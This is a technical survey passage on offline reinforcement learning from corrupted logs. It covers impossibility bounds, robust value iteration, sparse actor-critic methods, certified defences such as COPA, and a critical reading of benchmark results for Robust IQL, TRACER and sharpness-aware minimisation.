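In general, X gives a reward with probability $d\varepsilon/2$ and Y with probability $d\varepsilon$. If Y has an equal share of the records, $N/d$, about $\varepsilon N$ of them contain a reward, the most the adversary can erase. The learner then loses at least $d\varepsilon/4$ per step in one of the worlds. Reaching X or Y takes at most about $H/2$ steps, so the total loss is at least about $dH\varepsilon/8$. In the example with $H = 100$, this bound is 12.5.

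The two logs coincide with probability at least 1/4, because Y sometimes has more rewards than the adversary can erase. The learner therefore fails with probability at least 1/8 in one of the worlds. (The printed theorem claims more, that no method succeeds with probability above 1/4, but the proof doesn't establish this.)

Once the number of features $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the limit is of order $H$, and no method can guarantee anything useful. With 30% of the records corrupted, as in the usual D4RL test, this happens at only about four features. Robust methods can still score well in that test because the corrupted records are chosen at random. Maity and Mitra's guarantee for Q-learning also assumes random corruption.

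### Why robust averages escape the dimension

Statisticians can estimate an average in many dimensions without this problem. Suppose each of the 10,000 records listed 100 measurements of one patient. Corrupting 100 records would then affect only 1% of the data on each measurement. Some algorithms estimate all the averages with an error that doesn't grow with the number of measurements per patient.

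In the policy problem, each record describes only one pair, so the learner has to estimate 100 separate averages. The adversary can concentrate all its corrupted records on one pair, which raises that pair's contamination from 1% to 100%.

Robust regression also has to combine evidence across inputs, but researchers usually judge it by its average error on inputs like those in the data. If a critic is wrong by 1 on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the log, that error adds only 0.01 to its mean squared error. But a policy can visit that pair far more often than it appears in the log, and if false rewards make the pair look like the best one, the policy will keep choosing it.

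A learner that can still collect data can check a suspicious state-action pair by trying it again. The best lower limit Zhang and colleagues knew of for that setting was $H\varepsilon$, without the factor $d$, though no known method reached it without extra help.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the offline limit, robust least-squares value iteration. It has no separate actor and works backwards from the last step:

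1. Split the log at random into $H$ parts, one for each step, and set the value after the last step to zero.
2. For step $h$, compute each record's target, the logged reward plus the estimated value of the next state at step $h+1$.
3. Fit the targets to the features with a robust regression routine, which gives the weights $\hat w_h$.
4. Set $Q_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h - \Gamma_h(s,a)$, where $\Gamma_h$ is a penalty for uncertainty, and clip the result to the possible range.
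5. Choose the action with the highest $Q_h$ in each state, use its value as the state's value, and move to step $h-1$.

Using a separate part of the data for each step keeps the errors in one step's values independent of the records that the next regression uses. The method works with any robust regression routine that meets certain error bounds, and the statistics literature has several such routines.

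If the log covers every direction in the feature space, the method needs no penalty. Let $\xi$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data distribution. With one feature per pair, $\xi$ is just the rarest pair's share of the log. The policy then falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2N}} + \frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon ,$$

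where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is some power of $d$. Since $\xi$ is at most $1/d$, the second term is at best of order $H^3d\varepsilon$. This matches the lower limit in $d$ and ε but is larger by a factor of $H^2$. That factor matters in practice. With $d = 100$ and $H = 10$, and ignoring constants, the bound is below the maximum return only if fewer than one record in 10,000 is false.

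Most logs don't cover everything. For those, Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any other policy the log covers reasonably well. They measure this coverage by a number $\kappa$, which with one feature per pair is the largest ratio between how often the other policy visits a pair and how often the log contains it. The shortfall is then at most about

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\kappa}\;\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\sqrt N} + \big((\sigma+H)H + H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon} .$$

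The second term now grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much worse for small ε. At ε = 0.0001, the square root is 0.01.

The square root comes from the penalty, which, with one feature per pair, is about $H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu}$ for a pair that makes up a share $\nu$ of the log. An older penalty from online learning, $H\varepsilon/\nu$, is smaller whenever $\nu$ is above $\varepsilon$. For a pair with 1% of the records and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the new penalty is $0.1H$ and the older one is $0.01H$. But in a simulation with three features, the older penalty grew rapidly as the log covered one direction less well, while the new penalty and the largest damage an adversary could do both stayed bounded. Neither penalty was tight everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better one could replace $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$.

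### Why more data doesn't close the gap

In both bounds, the first term shrinks to zero as the log grows, but the second remains. No method could remove the second term entirely, because the number of records the adversary can corrupt grows with the log. With 10 million records over the same 100 pairs, each pair has 100,000 records, and the adversary can corrupt 1% of the log, which is also 100,000 records, so worlds A and B still produce logs that look the same.

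More data does help if the number of false records is fixed. If a sensor failure spoils 100 records, they make up 1% of a log of 10,000 but only 0.001% of a log of 10 million. The earlier bounds of order $\zeta/n$ and $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$ also shrink with more data if the cumulative corruption $\zeta$ is fixed.

### Why no method can adapt to an unknown ε

The method for full coverage doesn't need the value of ε, provided its regression routine doesn't need it either. The method for partial coverage uses ε to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a problem with one step and two actions to prove that no method for partial coverage can do without ε.

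Suppose a log of 10,000 records contains action 1 only 100 times, always with a reward of 1. The other 9,900 records are of action 2, which paid 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Two worlds could have produced this log:

- In the first, the log is clean and action 1 always pays.
- In the second, action 1 never pays, and an adversary with a budget of 1% changed all 100 of its rewards from 0 to 1.

Any method whose loss goes to zero as clean logs grow has to choose action 1 here, because the log may be clean. In the second world, this choice gives a loss of 0.5.

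More generally, let action 1 make up a share $p$ of the log, with an observed average reward of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/(2p)$. If the adversary raised that average by $\varepsilon/p$, the true average is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon/(2p)$, and choosing action 1 gives a loss of $\varepsilon/(2p)$. Setting $p = \varepsilon$ makes the loss 0.5 however small $\varepsilon$ is.

A learner that knew ε was 1% could choose action 2. This would be right in the second world, where the log covers the best action almost perfectly ($\kappa$ is about 1.01). The learner would lose 0.5 in the first world, but there the best action makes up only 1% of the log, so $\kappa$ is 100 and $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ is 1. A guarantee of order $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ allows that loss. Knowing ε therefore lets a learner meet the guarantee in both worlds, but it would still give up the good action if the log were clean.

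The result is consistent with the guarantee under full coverage. In this log $\xi$ is 0.01, so $\varepsilon/\xi$ is 1, and that guarantee also allows a loss of 0.5.

An upper bound on ε is enough for the partial-coverage method, but a loose bound makes the penalty too large. Setting ε to 10% to be safe makes the penalty about three times as large as setting it to 1%.

Online learners can avoid the problem by trying both actions equally often. Action 1 then makes up half the data, so changing 1% of the records moves its average by at most 0.02. The online guarantee for natural policy gradient doesn't require knowing ε.

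### More features than trajectories

All the bounds above contain a power of $d$ divided by $\sqrt N$, so they are useless when there are more features than samples. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study this case, assuming that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the rewards and transitions and that the learner doesn't know which. The adversary can change a share ε of the $N$ logged trajectories.

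Under full coverage, value iteration still works. With no penalty and a robust regression routine designed for sparse weights, the damage from false trajectories is of order $H^3s\sqrt\varepsilon/\xi$, and $d$ appears only in a logarithm in another term. An actor-critic version has the same rate, and both run in polynomial time. Each feature may now be as large as 1, so $\xi$ doesn't have to shrink with $d$. For example, $\xi$ is 1 if the features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1.

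Under partial coverage, value iteration needs its penalty again, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state and so tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. The standard proof handles this by making the penalty large enough to cover the critic's error at every state–action pair.

The true weights and the estimated ones have at most $s$ nonzero entries each, so the error involves at most $2s$ features. Since the learner doesn't know which, the penalty has to allow for the worst set of $2s$ features at each pair:

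$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \alpha_h \max_{|S|\le 2s} \big\|\phi_S(s,a)\big\|_{\hat\Sigma_h^{-1}} .$$

Here $\phi_S$ keeps only the features in the set $S$, $\alpha_h$ bounds the regression error, and the norm gives more weight to features the log covers poorly.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally well-covered features, each equal to 1 at 5% of the pairs and 0 elsewhere. With $s = 5$, the error involves at most ten features. At a typical pair, a fixed set of ten contains half an active feature on average. But about 50 of the 1,000 features are active there, so all ten features in the worst set are active. The sum under the penalty's square root is therefore 20 times as large as it would be if the learner knew the right set, and this happens at nearly every pair.

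Tran and colleagues use an example in which each feature is active half the time, so the worst set contains only twice as many active features as a fixed set does on average. This makes the failure look milder than it can be, although the absolute difference still grows with the log because it is divided by a constant that usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. In either case, the guarantee fails, but value iteration might still do better than its bound.

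### How an actor-critic method avoids the penalty

An actor-critic method can fix the policy first and evaluate it afterwards. The critic then doesn't need low estimates everywhere. It only needs one number that is too low, the value of the current policy $\pi$ at the starting state $s_1$. Tran and colleagues obtain it by solving

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_H}\ \sum_a \pi_1(a|s_1)\,\phi(s_1,a)^\top w_1$$

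under three constraints at each step $h$:

- The predictions from $w_h$ stay within $\alpha_h$ of those from the robust regression, whose targets use $w_{h+1}$ for the next state's value.
- The absolute values of the weights add up to at most $H+1-h$.
- At most $s$ of the weights are nonzero.

The critic selects the sparse set of weights that gives the current policy the lowest value among all those that fit the log well enough. If $\alpha_h$ is large enough, the true weights are among the candidates, so this lowest value can't exceed the true value.

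The actor chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\phi(s,a)^\top v_h)$. After each evaluation, it adds a small multiple of the critic's weights to $v_h$, much like the actor in Cayci and Eryilmaz's method. The number of rounds equals the number of trajectories.

The proof first shows that the critic's weights are exactly right for a slightly altered problem, in which the current policy earns no more than in the real one. It then uses the regression error on the logged data to bound the error on the states that the best policy visits, which introduces a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ compares the logged data with those states only along directions with at most $2s$ nonzero entries. Finally, a standard result for the actor's updates bounds the policies' average loss over all rounds.

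The final rate depends on the regression routine. A slow one has the best possible statistical error, but it has to search over sets of features, which is intractable in general. A fast one runs in polynomial time with a larger error. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term of order $H^3/\sqrt N$, the theorems give:

| Regression routine | Error that shrinks with more data | Damage from false trajectories |
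|---|---|---|
| Slow | $H^3\sqrt\kappa\,s^{3/4}N^{-1/4}$ | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$ |
| Fast | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\,N^{-1/4}$ | $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\;\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |

At ε = 0.0001, the factor for false trajectories is 0.01 with the slow routine and 0.1 with the fast one. Halving the first error takes 16 times as many trajectories with either routine.

Even with the fast routine, the whole method isn't fast, because the critic's limit on the number of nonzero weights makes its minimisation hard. No polynomial-time solution is known without further assumptions about the data, and dropping the limit would bring back a factor of $\sqrt d$. Setting $\alpha_h$ also requires knowing ε, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

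This is consistent with the lower limit of $dH\varepsilon$ because the coverage term $\kappa$ can grow with $d$. In the example with 100 pairs, each feature is active in only 1% of the records, so a policy that stays at one pair can have a $\kappa$ of 100. Sparsity helps when each record contains information about many features at once, as in the example with 100 measurements per patient.

### Certificates for a particular log

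A lower limit describes the worst problem for each method, and a user's own problem may be much easier. One can instead compute a guarantee, called a certificate, for a particular log and trained policy.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the log into parts, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on the action in each state. In its Atari tests, it assigns each trajectory to one of 50 parts by adding up all the trajectory's pixel values and taking the remainder after division by 50. The assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, so changing one trajectory can't move the others to a different part.

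Adding or removing a trajectory changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 36 policies vote for one action and 14 for another. If ten votes switch, the first action still wins 26 to 24. The certificate for this state therefore covers ten added or removed trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as one removal and one addition, possibly in different parts, so the certificate covers only five replacements.

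Even a unanimous vote of 50 can be overturned if more than 25 votes switch. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the largest certificate covers about 0.02% of the 121,892 logged trajectories. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the largest certificate covers about 0.01% of 209,049. Certifying 1% of the Freeway log by plain voting would require splitting it into more than 2,400 parts, with about 50 trajectories in each.

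Voting can also lower the score on clean data. The table shows average rewards with DQN and 50 parts, including two versions that pool the votes from several recent states. Highway is a driving simulator.

| Task | One policy, whole log | Vote on current state | Vote over 4 states | Vote over up to 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
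| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

Pooling helps in Freeway, where walking forward is usually right for many steps in a row, and it also strengthens the certificates there. It does badly in the other two tasks, which require quick changes of action. (The Breakout score for a single policy has a standard deviation of 117, so the loss there is uncertain.)

A stable action isn't necessarily a good one, since a program that always walked forward, whatever the log contained, would have a perfect certificate. Wu and colleagues therefore also certify the total reward. They work out which actions an adversary with a given budget could cause in each state, follow every trajectory that could result, and take the lowest total. This works only if the environment is deterministic and the number of actions is finite. The number of trajectories grows exponentially, so they stopped after 400 steps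 in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's data in a trained model. It adds random noise to every training update, which limits how much a few changed trajectories can alter the probabilities of the possible trained policies. If returns lie between 0 and $b$ and the expected return on the original log is $J$, the expected return after up to $r$ changes is at least

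$$e^{-c}\,(J - bq),$$

where $c$ and $q$ depend on $r$ and the amount of noise. When $q$ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half its return as long as $c$ is below about 0.69. The bound applies to continuous actions and random environments too, because it doesn't depend on how the policy earns its return.

The paper reports that in Freeway this method guarantees at least half the return even if 7.17% of the trajectories are changed, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of that difference comes from the size of the logs. The new method's log has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70 of them, while 0.008% of COPA's log is about 10. In Breakout, the numbers are about 75 and 16.

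A fairer comparison is the average number of changed trajectories an action can tolerate, with both methods in the same setting and at similar clean scores. With DQN, the average in Freeway was 58.7 for the newer method and 10.1 for COPA's vote on the current state. In Breakout, the difference was small, 7.6 versus 6.6.

More noise gives stronger certificates but worse policies. On unaltered data, IQL's average return on HalfCheetah fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5 at the lowest noise level tested and 83.4 at the highest.

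## Where the defences fail in experiments

Lower bounds describe the worst case. In experiments with ordinary noise, the defences perform worst when the logged states are wrong, and the example of fitting a straight line illustrates one reason.

Suppose a critic has one feature $x$ and predicts $wx$. The log contains 98 sound records with $x = 1$ and a target of 1, so the right slope is 1. It also contains two false records with $x = 50$ and a target of −50. Least squares gives a slope of −0.96. The Huber loss with $\delta = 1$ gives −0.98, which is slightly worse.

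The Huber loss limits the influence of each record's error, but the record's input still multiplies that influence. A record with target $y$ contributes $x\,\ell_\delta'(y - wx)$ to the negative gradient with respect to $w$. The magnitude of this contribution is at most $\delta$ for a sound record and $50\delta$ for a false one. The 98 sound records can therefore contribute at most $98\delta$ in total and the two false ones $100\delta$, so the false records outweigh the sound ones at any threshold. At a slope of −0.98, the false records have errors of 0.98, which is below the threshold, while the sound records have errors of 1.98, so the loss limits the influence of the sound records as if they were the outliers.

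A single false record at $x = 50$ would still lower the slope to 0.49, whereas one at $x = 1$ would lower it only to 0.99. An ensemble of such critics wouldn't help, because they would all converge to the same slope and their estimates wouldn't differ. A more flexible critic would be less affected. With an intercept, for example, the line could pass exactly through both groups of records and still be right at $x = 1$.

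### False states in the robot tests

Leverage can't fully explain the robot scores, because the noise in those tests moves each state variable by at most one standard deviation. Moderate noise also weakens a fitted relationship. If 30% of the records have uniform noise of this size, the noise adds about 0.1 to a normalised variable's variance of 1, and least squares with that variable alone shrinks the slope to 1/1.1, or 0.91, of its true value. The slope shrinks much more for combinations of variables that hardly vary in clean data, which exist because a robot's joints move together. If a combination has a variance of 0.01, its slope shrinks to 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, of its true value, so it has almost no effect on the critic's estimates.

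Robust IQL's actor is also vulnerable to outliers, because the method applies the Huber loss only to its critics and trains the policy with weighted squared error on the same corrupted states.

Yang and colleagues found false states the hardest kind of corruption for Robust IQL and blame the shift between the logged states and the real ones. Their scores for 30% false states show no consistent winner:

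| Robot and attack | Plain copying | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 33.4 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 27.3 | 33.7 |
| Walker2d, random | 9.6 | 19.4 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 54.5 |
| Hopper, random | 21.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 65.2 |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 34.5 | 5.0 | 32.6 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Walker2d, adversarial | 12.7 | 61.8 | 37.7 | 70.0 | 57.4 |
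| Hopper, adversarial | 21.6 | 78.0 | 32.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |

CQL, which has no defence against false records, beats Robust IQL by 27 points on Hopper under adversarial corruption but scores only 5.0 on HalfCheetah. Decision Transformer has the best score in all three random tests, but with random false actions it averages 20.7 over the three robots, against 72.7 for Robust IQL. It also scores 0.0 in every corrupted AntMaze test.

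Larger errors in the states often did less harm. Yang and colleagues also ran Walker2d and Hopper with noise of up to two standard deviations. IQL and Robust IQL scored higher than they had with smaller noise in seven of the eight comparisons, although one gain was only 0.2 points. Robust IQL's score on Walker2d with random noise rose from 28.4 to 50.3. Neither leverage nor the shrinking slope predicts this. It may be because a neural network can more easily separate badly distorted states from real ones, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

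### Several errors per record, and small logs

When each of a record's four elements is false 30% of the time, about 35% of records contain at least two false elements. A method that checks one element against the others then has fewer correct elements to compare it with. In the TRACER tests, Yang and colleagues found that Robust IQL could then do worse than undefended IQL, scoring 9.2 against 16.6 on Walker2d with adversarial corruption.

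Results from corrupting one element at a time can therefore be a poor guide to how a method performs when several are corrupted together. In the two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, Robust IQL scored between 12.5 and 64.6 with only one element corrupted. With all four corrupted at the same rates and scales, Robust IQL and IQL scored 0.0 on both tasks, and TRACER scored 7.5 and 6.6. On the Hopper log that mixes expert and medium-quality runs, Robust IQL scored at least 76.2 with any single element corrupted, but 3.9 with all four. The batch sizes differed, so corruption may not account for the whole drop. TRACER scored 55.5 on that log with all four corrupted.

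TRACER's lead over Robust IQL shrinks as more of the log becomes false. These are the scores on Hopper's medium-replay log with random corruption of all four elements:

| Corruption rate per element | Records with any error | Robust IQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 43.9 | 79.6 |
| 20% | 59% | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 30% | 76% | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| 40% | 87% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 94% | 15.6 | 19.7 |

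Plain copying scored 18.5 at the 30% rate, so little of the benefit remains at the higher rates.

Small logs cause similar trouble because they have fewer sound records to outweigh each false one. In the random tests on small logs, Robust IQL fell slightly behind plain copying. Lack of redundancy also limits sequence models. Some earlier methods hide whole states or actions during training so that the model learns to infer them from the rest of the trajectory. Xu and colleagues found that when states were false, hiding raw values worked worse than dropping some of the model's internal features. They attribute this to corrupted trajectories having less redundant information.

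### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Xu and Chen's optimiser for flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation, leaves both the log and the loss function alone. For parameters $\theta$, a loss $L$ and a radius $\rho$, each update has two steps:

1. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.
2. Compute the gradient at $\theta'$ and use it to update the original $\theta$.

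This approximately minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. At a minimum with curvature $k$, the highest nearby loss is about $k\rho^2/2$ above the loss at the minimum itself. With $\rho = 0.1$, the difference is 0.5 for a curvature of 100 and 0.005 for a curvature of 1, so the method favours a flatter minimum even if its loss is slightly higher.

Xu and Chen applied it only to the network for $V$. The table sets the IQL averages given earlier beside those for Robust IQL in the same tests:

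| Learner | Random, ordinary optimiser | Random, sharpness-aware | Adversarial, ordinary optimiser | Adversarial, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

In the abstract of their paper's AAAI 2026 version, Xu and Chen claim consistent and significant improvements. That holds for IQL, whose score rose in all twelve tests, although Hopper accounts for 79% of the gain in the adversarial tests. On Hopper with false states, actions and rewards, IQL's score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, with a spread of 27.9 across three training runs.

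Adding the new optimiser to Robust IQL lowered its score in four of the twelve tests. The largest drop was from 60.4 to 49.8, again on Hopper when an adversary corrupted three elements. Combining two defences can therefore do worse than using one. Under random corruption, IQL with the new optimiser also scored higher than Robust IQL with the same optimiser.

An experiment on HalfCheetah with false states casts some doubt on sharp minima as the cause. Robust IQL averaged 26.0 without the new optimiser and 29.0 with it applied to $V$, but only about 23 with it applied to $Q$ or to the policy. All three networks take the false states as inputs, so if sharp minima were the general problem, flattening them should help more than one network. Xu and Chen report no scores on clean logs, so some of the gain could be an ordinary improvement in training.

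### Settings that depend on a clean simulator

The best settings for each of these methods vary with the task and the kind of corruption. For Robust IQL on HalfCheetah with random corruption, Yang and colleagues used a Huber threshold of 0.1 for false states, 0.5 for false actions and 3.0 for false rewards or next states. On Hopper with false rewards, they used 1.0 for random errors and 0.1 for adversarial ones, so anyone copying these settings would need to know whether someone had tampered with the log deliberately.

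The values came from the search over 24 combinations mentioned earlier, but the paper doesn't say which score was used to choose them. The only performance measure it reports is the return in the clean simulator. If the values were chosen by that return, luck would also raise the reported scores. For example, if all 24 combinations were equally good and each four-run average had a standard error of 4 points, the highest average would be about 8 points above the true level.

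Yang and colleagues tuned TRACER's threshold on Hopper, which raised the number of tests it won against Robust IQL from five to seven out of eight. In the test with adversarial false rewards, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 raised TRACER's score from 51.3 to 82.2, though with only two training runs. Robust IQL had scored 65.8 in that test, so the choice of threshold determined which method scored higher.

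The TRACER paper describes a low threshold as close to absolute error, while the Robust IQL appendix describes the opposite, so users can't simply carry a threshold from one paper to the other. The radius in sharpness-aware minimisation also varied, between 0.1 and 1.0.

None of these three papers tests a way to choose the settings from the corrupted log alone. Holding back part of the log and picking the settings that predict it best can fail, because the held-back part contains false records too. Suppose the held-back data have the same mixture as the example with 98 rewards of 1 and two false ones of −50. The undefended estimate of −0.02 has a mean squared error of 50.98 and the Huber estimate of 0.98 has one of 51.98, so this method selects the undefended critic.

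Mean absolute error reverses the result, at 2.00 for the undefended estimate and 1.04 for the Huber one. But absolute error fails when the extreme rewards are real. For the action that gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 11 the tenth time, an estimate of 1 scores better than the correct value of 2. Choosing the validation score therefore requires deciding in advance whether the extremes are false, and the impossibility result for an unknown $\varepsilon$ shows that no general method can decide this from the log alone.

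A user can put an upper bound on the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ by checking randomly chosen records against a source independent of the log. If 300 such records contain no errors, $\varepsilon$ is below 1% with about 95% confidence, though the check doesn't show where any remaining errors are.

Yang and colleagues found that Robust IQL was more stable and needed less tuning when its policy was a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action per state. With careful tuning, the single-action version could do better on average at high corruption rates, but a user without a simulator for tuning might prefer the more stable version.

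### Accidents and other true rare events

If the two rewards of −50 are accurate records of accidents, the action's average reward is −0.02, and least squares estimates it correctly. The Huber loss still gives 0.98 and the capped loss still gives 1. With either of these estimates, the actor prefers this action to the one worth 0.8 and loses an average of 0.82 per visit.

This loss is bigger than the one the defence was meant to prevent. If the two records are false, an undefended actor switches to the action worth 0.8 and loses 0.2 on every visit. The defence therefore raises the average return only if the probability that the records are false exceeds 0.82/1.02, or about 80%.

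Repairing the log can permanently erase real accidents from the training data. The Robust Decision Transformer replaces rewards whose prediction errors are far above average, so it can erase rare accidents while keeping common ones. Suppose it predicts 1 everywhere and has a cut-off of five standard deviations. If accidents make up 2% of the rewards, their errors are seven standard deviations above the mean, and it replaces all of them. If they make up 4%, their errors are only 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and it replaces none. It then recalculates the returns-to-go from the replaced rewards, which removes the remaining trace of the erased accidents from the model's training data.

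The next state could help distinguish an accident from a faulty reward reading. After a crash, the next state should show a damaged or stationary vehicle, whereas a faulty reward reading doesn't affect the next state. Neither TRACER nor the Robust Decision Transformer uses the next state when predicting a reward.

The robot experiments can't show how often the defences discard true rare events in practice, because the simulators have almost no random accidents and the experimenters added only false extremes. A direct test would add both true and false extremes to a log and count how many of each a defence removes.

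AntMaze comes closest to testing whether a robust loss suppresses rare but real rewards, since its only reward is for reaching the goal. Robust IQL did about as well there as IQL when the actions were corrupted, so the Huber loss apparently didn't suppress the goal reward. But that reward is rare only in the log as a whole. The robot gets it every time it reaches the goal, so all the records from the goal agree. If an accident happens in 2% of visits to a state, the other 98% of records from that state show no accident.

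### How much the benchmarks reveal

Some tests with false rewards may be easier than they look. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) shows that offline methods can learn good and safe policies from many benchmark logs even when all the rewards are zero or have the wrong sign. The paper attributes this to pessimism combined with biased coverage. A pessimistic learner tries to stay in situations that the log covers, so if the log mostly shows a robot walking, the learner has a reason to keep the robot upright whatever the rewards are. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the log, any reward from a given class leads to a near-optimal policy.

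Yang and colleagues knew of this effect, which is why they made the random rewards in their corruption tests so large. But the effect isn't universal. In their tests, CQL scored −1.7 on HalfCheetah with 30% of the rewards reversed.

If every reward is zero, IQL and its relatives compute zero values and advantages and give every logged action the same weight, which amounts to plain copying. The score from copying therefore shows how much these methods can achieve without rewards. On the medium-replay logs, copying averages 23.8 and Robust IQL with random false rewards averages 70.5, so most of Robust IQL's score depends on reward information. On the logs that mix expert and middling runs, copying already averages 70.1 and Robust IQL averages 99.1, so a high score with false rewards is much weaker evidence of robustness there.

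Random corruption can do more damage than the "adversarial" attacks. For false states, Robust IQL averaged 39.4 under random corruption and 52.2 under adversarial corruption. The states that score worst under the critic used for the attack may not be the ones that do the most harm to a different learner.

The tests also scatter errors independently across records, whereas real faults often cluster. A wristband might fail for a whole week, or only in the rain. In the earlier example of 10,000 records spread over 100 state–action pairs, false records scattered at random would affect about one record per pair, and the other 99 could outweigh it. If an accidental fault put all the false records in one pair, it would do the same damage as the worst-case adversary.

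Real errors may also have a consistent direction, in which case they don't cancel out. If a sensor reads one standard deviation too high in 30% of the records, the average shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the shift.

Yang and colleagues also corrupted states and next states separately, even though the two usually come from the same sensor reading. They justify this partly by saying that data can change later, in storage, transmission or memory, and that separate corruption shows how vulnerable each element is. They left linked errors to future work, and Xu and colleagues later tested them.

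The tasks are also narrow. Most involve making a simulated robot walk or run, and the others include simulated mazes, kitchens and robot hands. Yang and colleagues also tested TRACER on lane-keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it did better than IQL and Robust IQL. They name noisy human preference data and attacks on safety-critical driving decisions as more realistic cases for future work.

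The experiments on Robust IQL, TRACER, the Robust Decision Transformer and sharpness-aware minimisation all used D4RL logs with added errors. The mobile health tests used a simulator based on real participants, again with added outliers. These tests therefore don't show how the defences handle naturally occurring faults. Testing that would be harder, because someone would have to establish which records were false and then evaluate the resulting policy safely.

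Most of the experiments evaluate the trained policy with perfect sensors, but a sensor that corrupted the log may still be faulty when the policy is in use. Xu and colleagues trained on corrupted data and then added noise to the states the policy observed during evaluation. They report that the Robust Decision Transformer remained robust.
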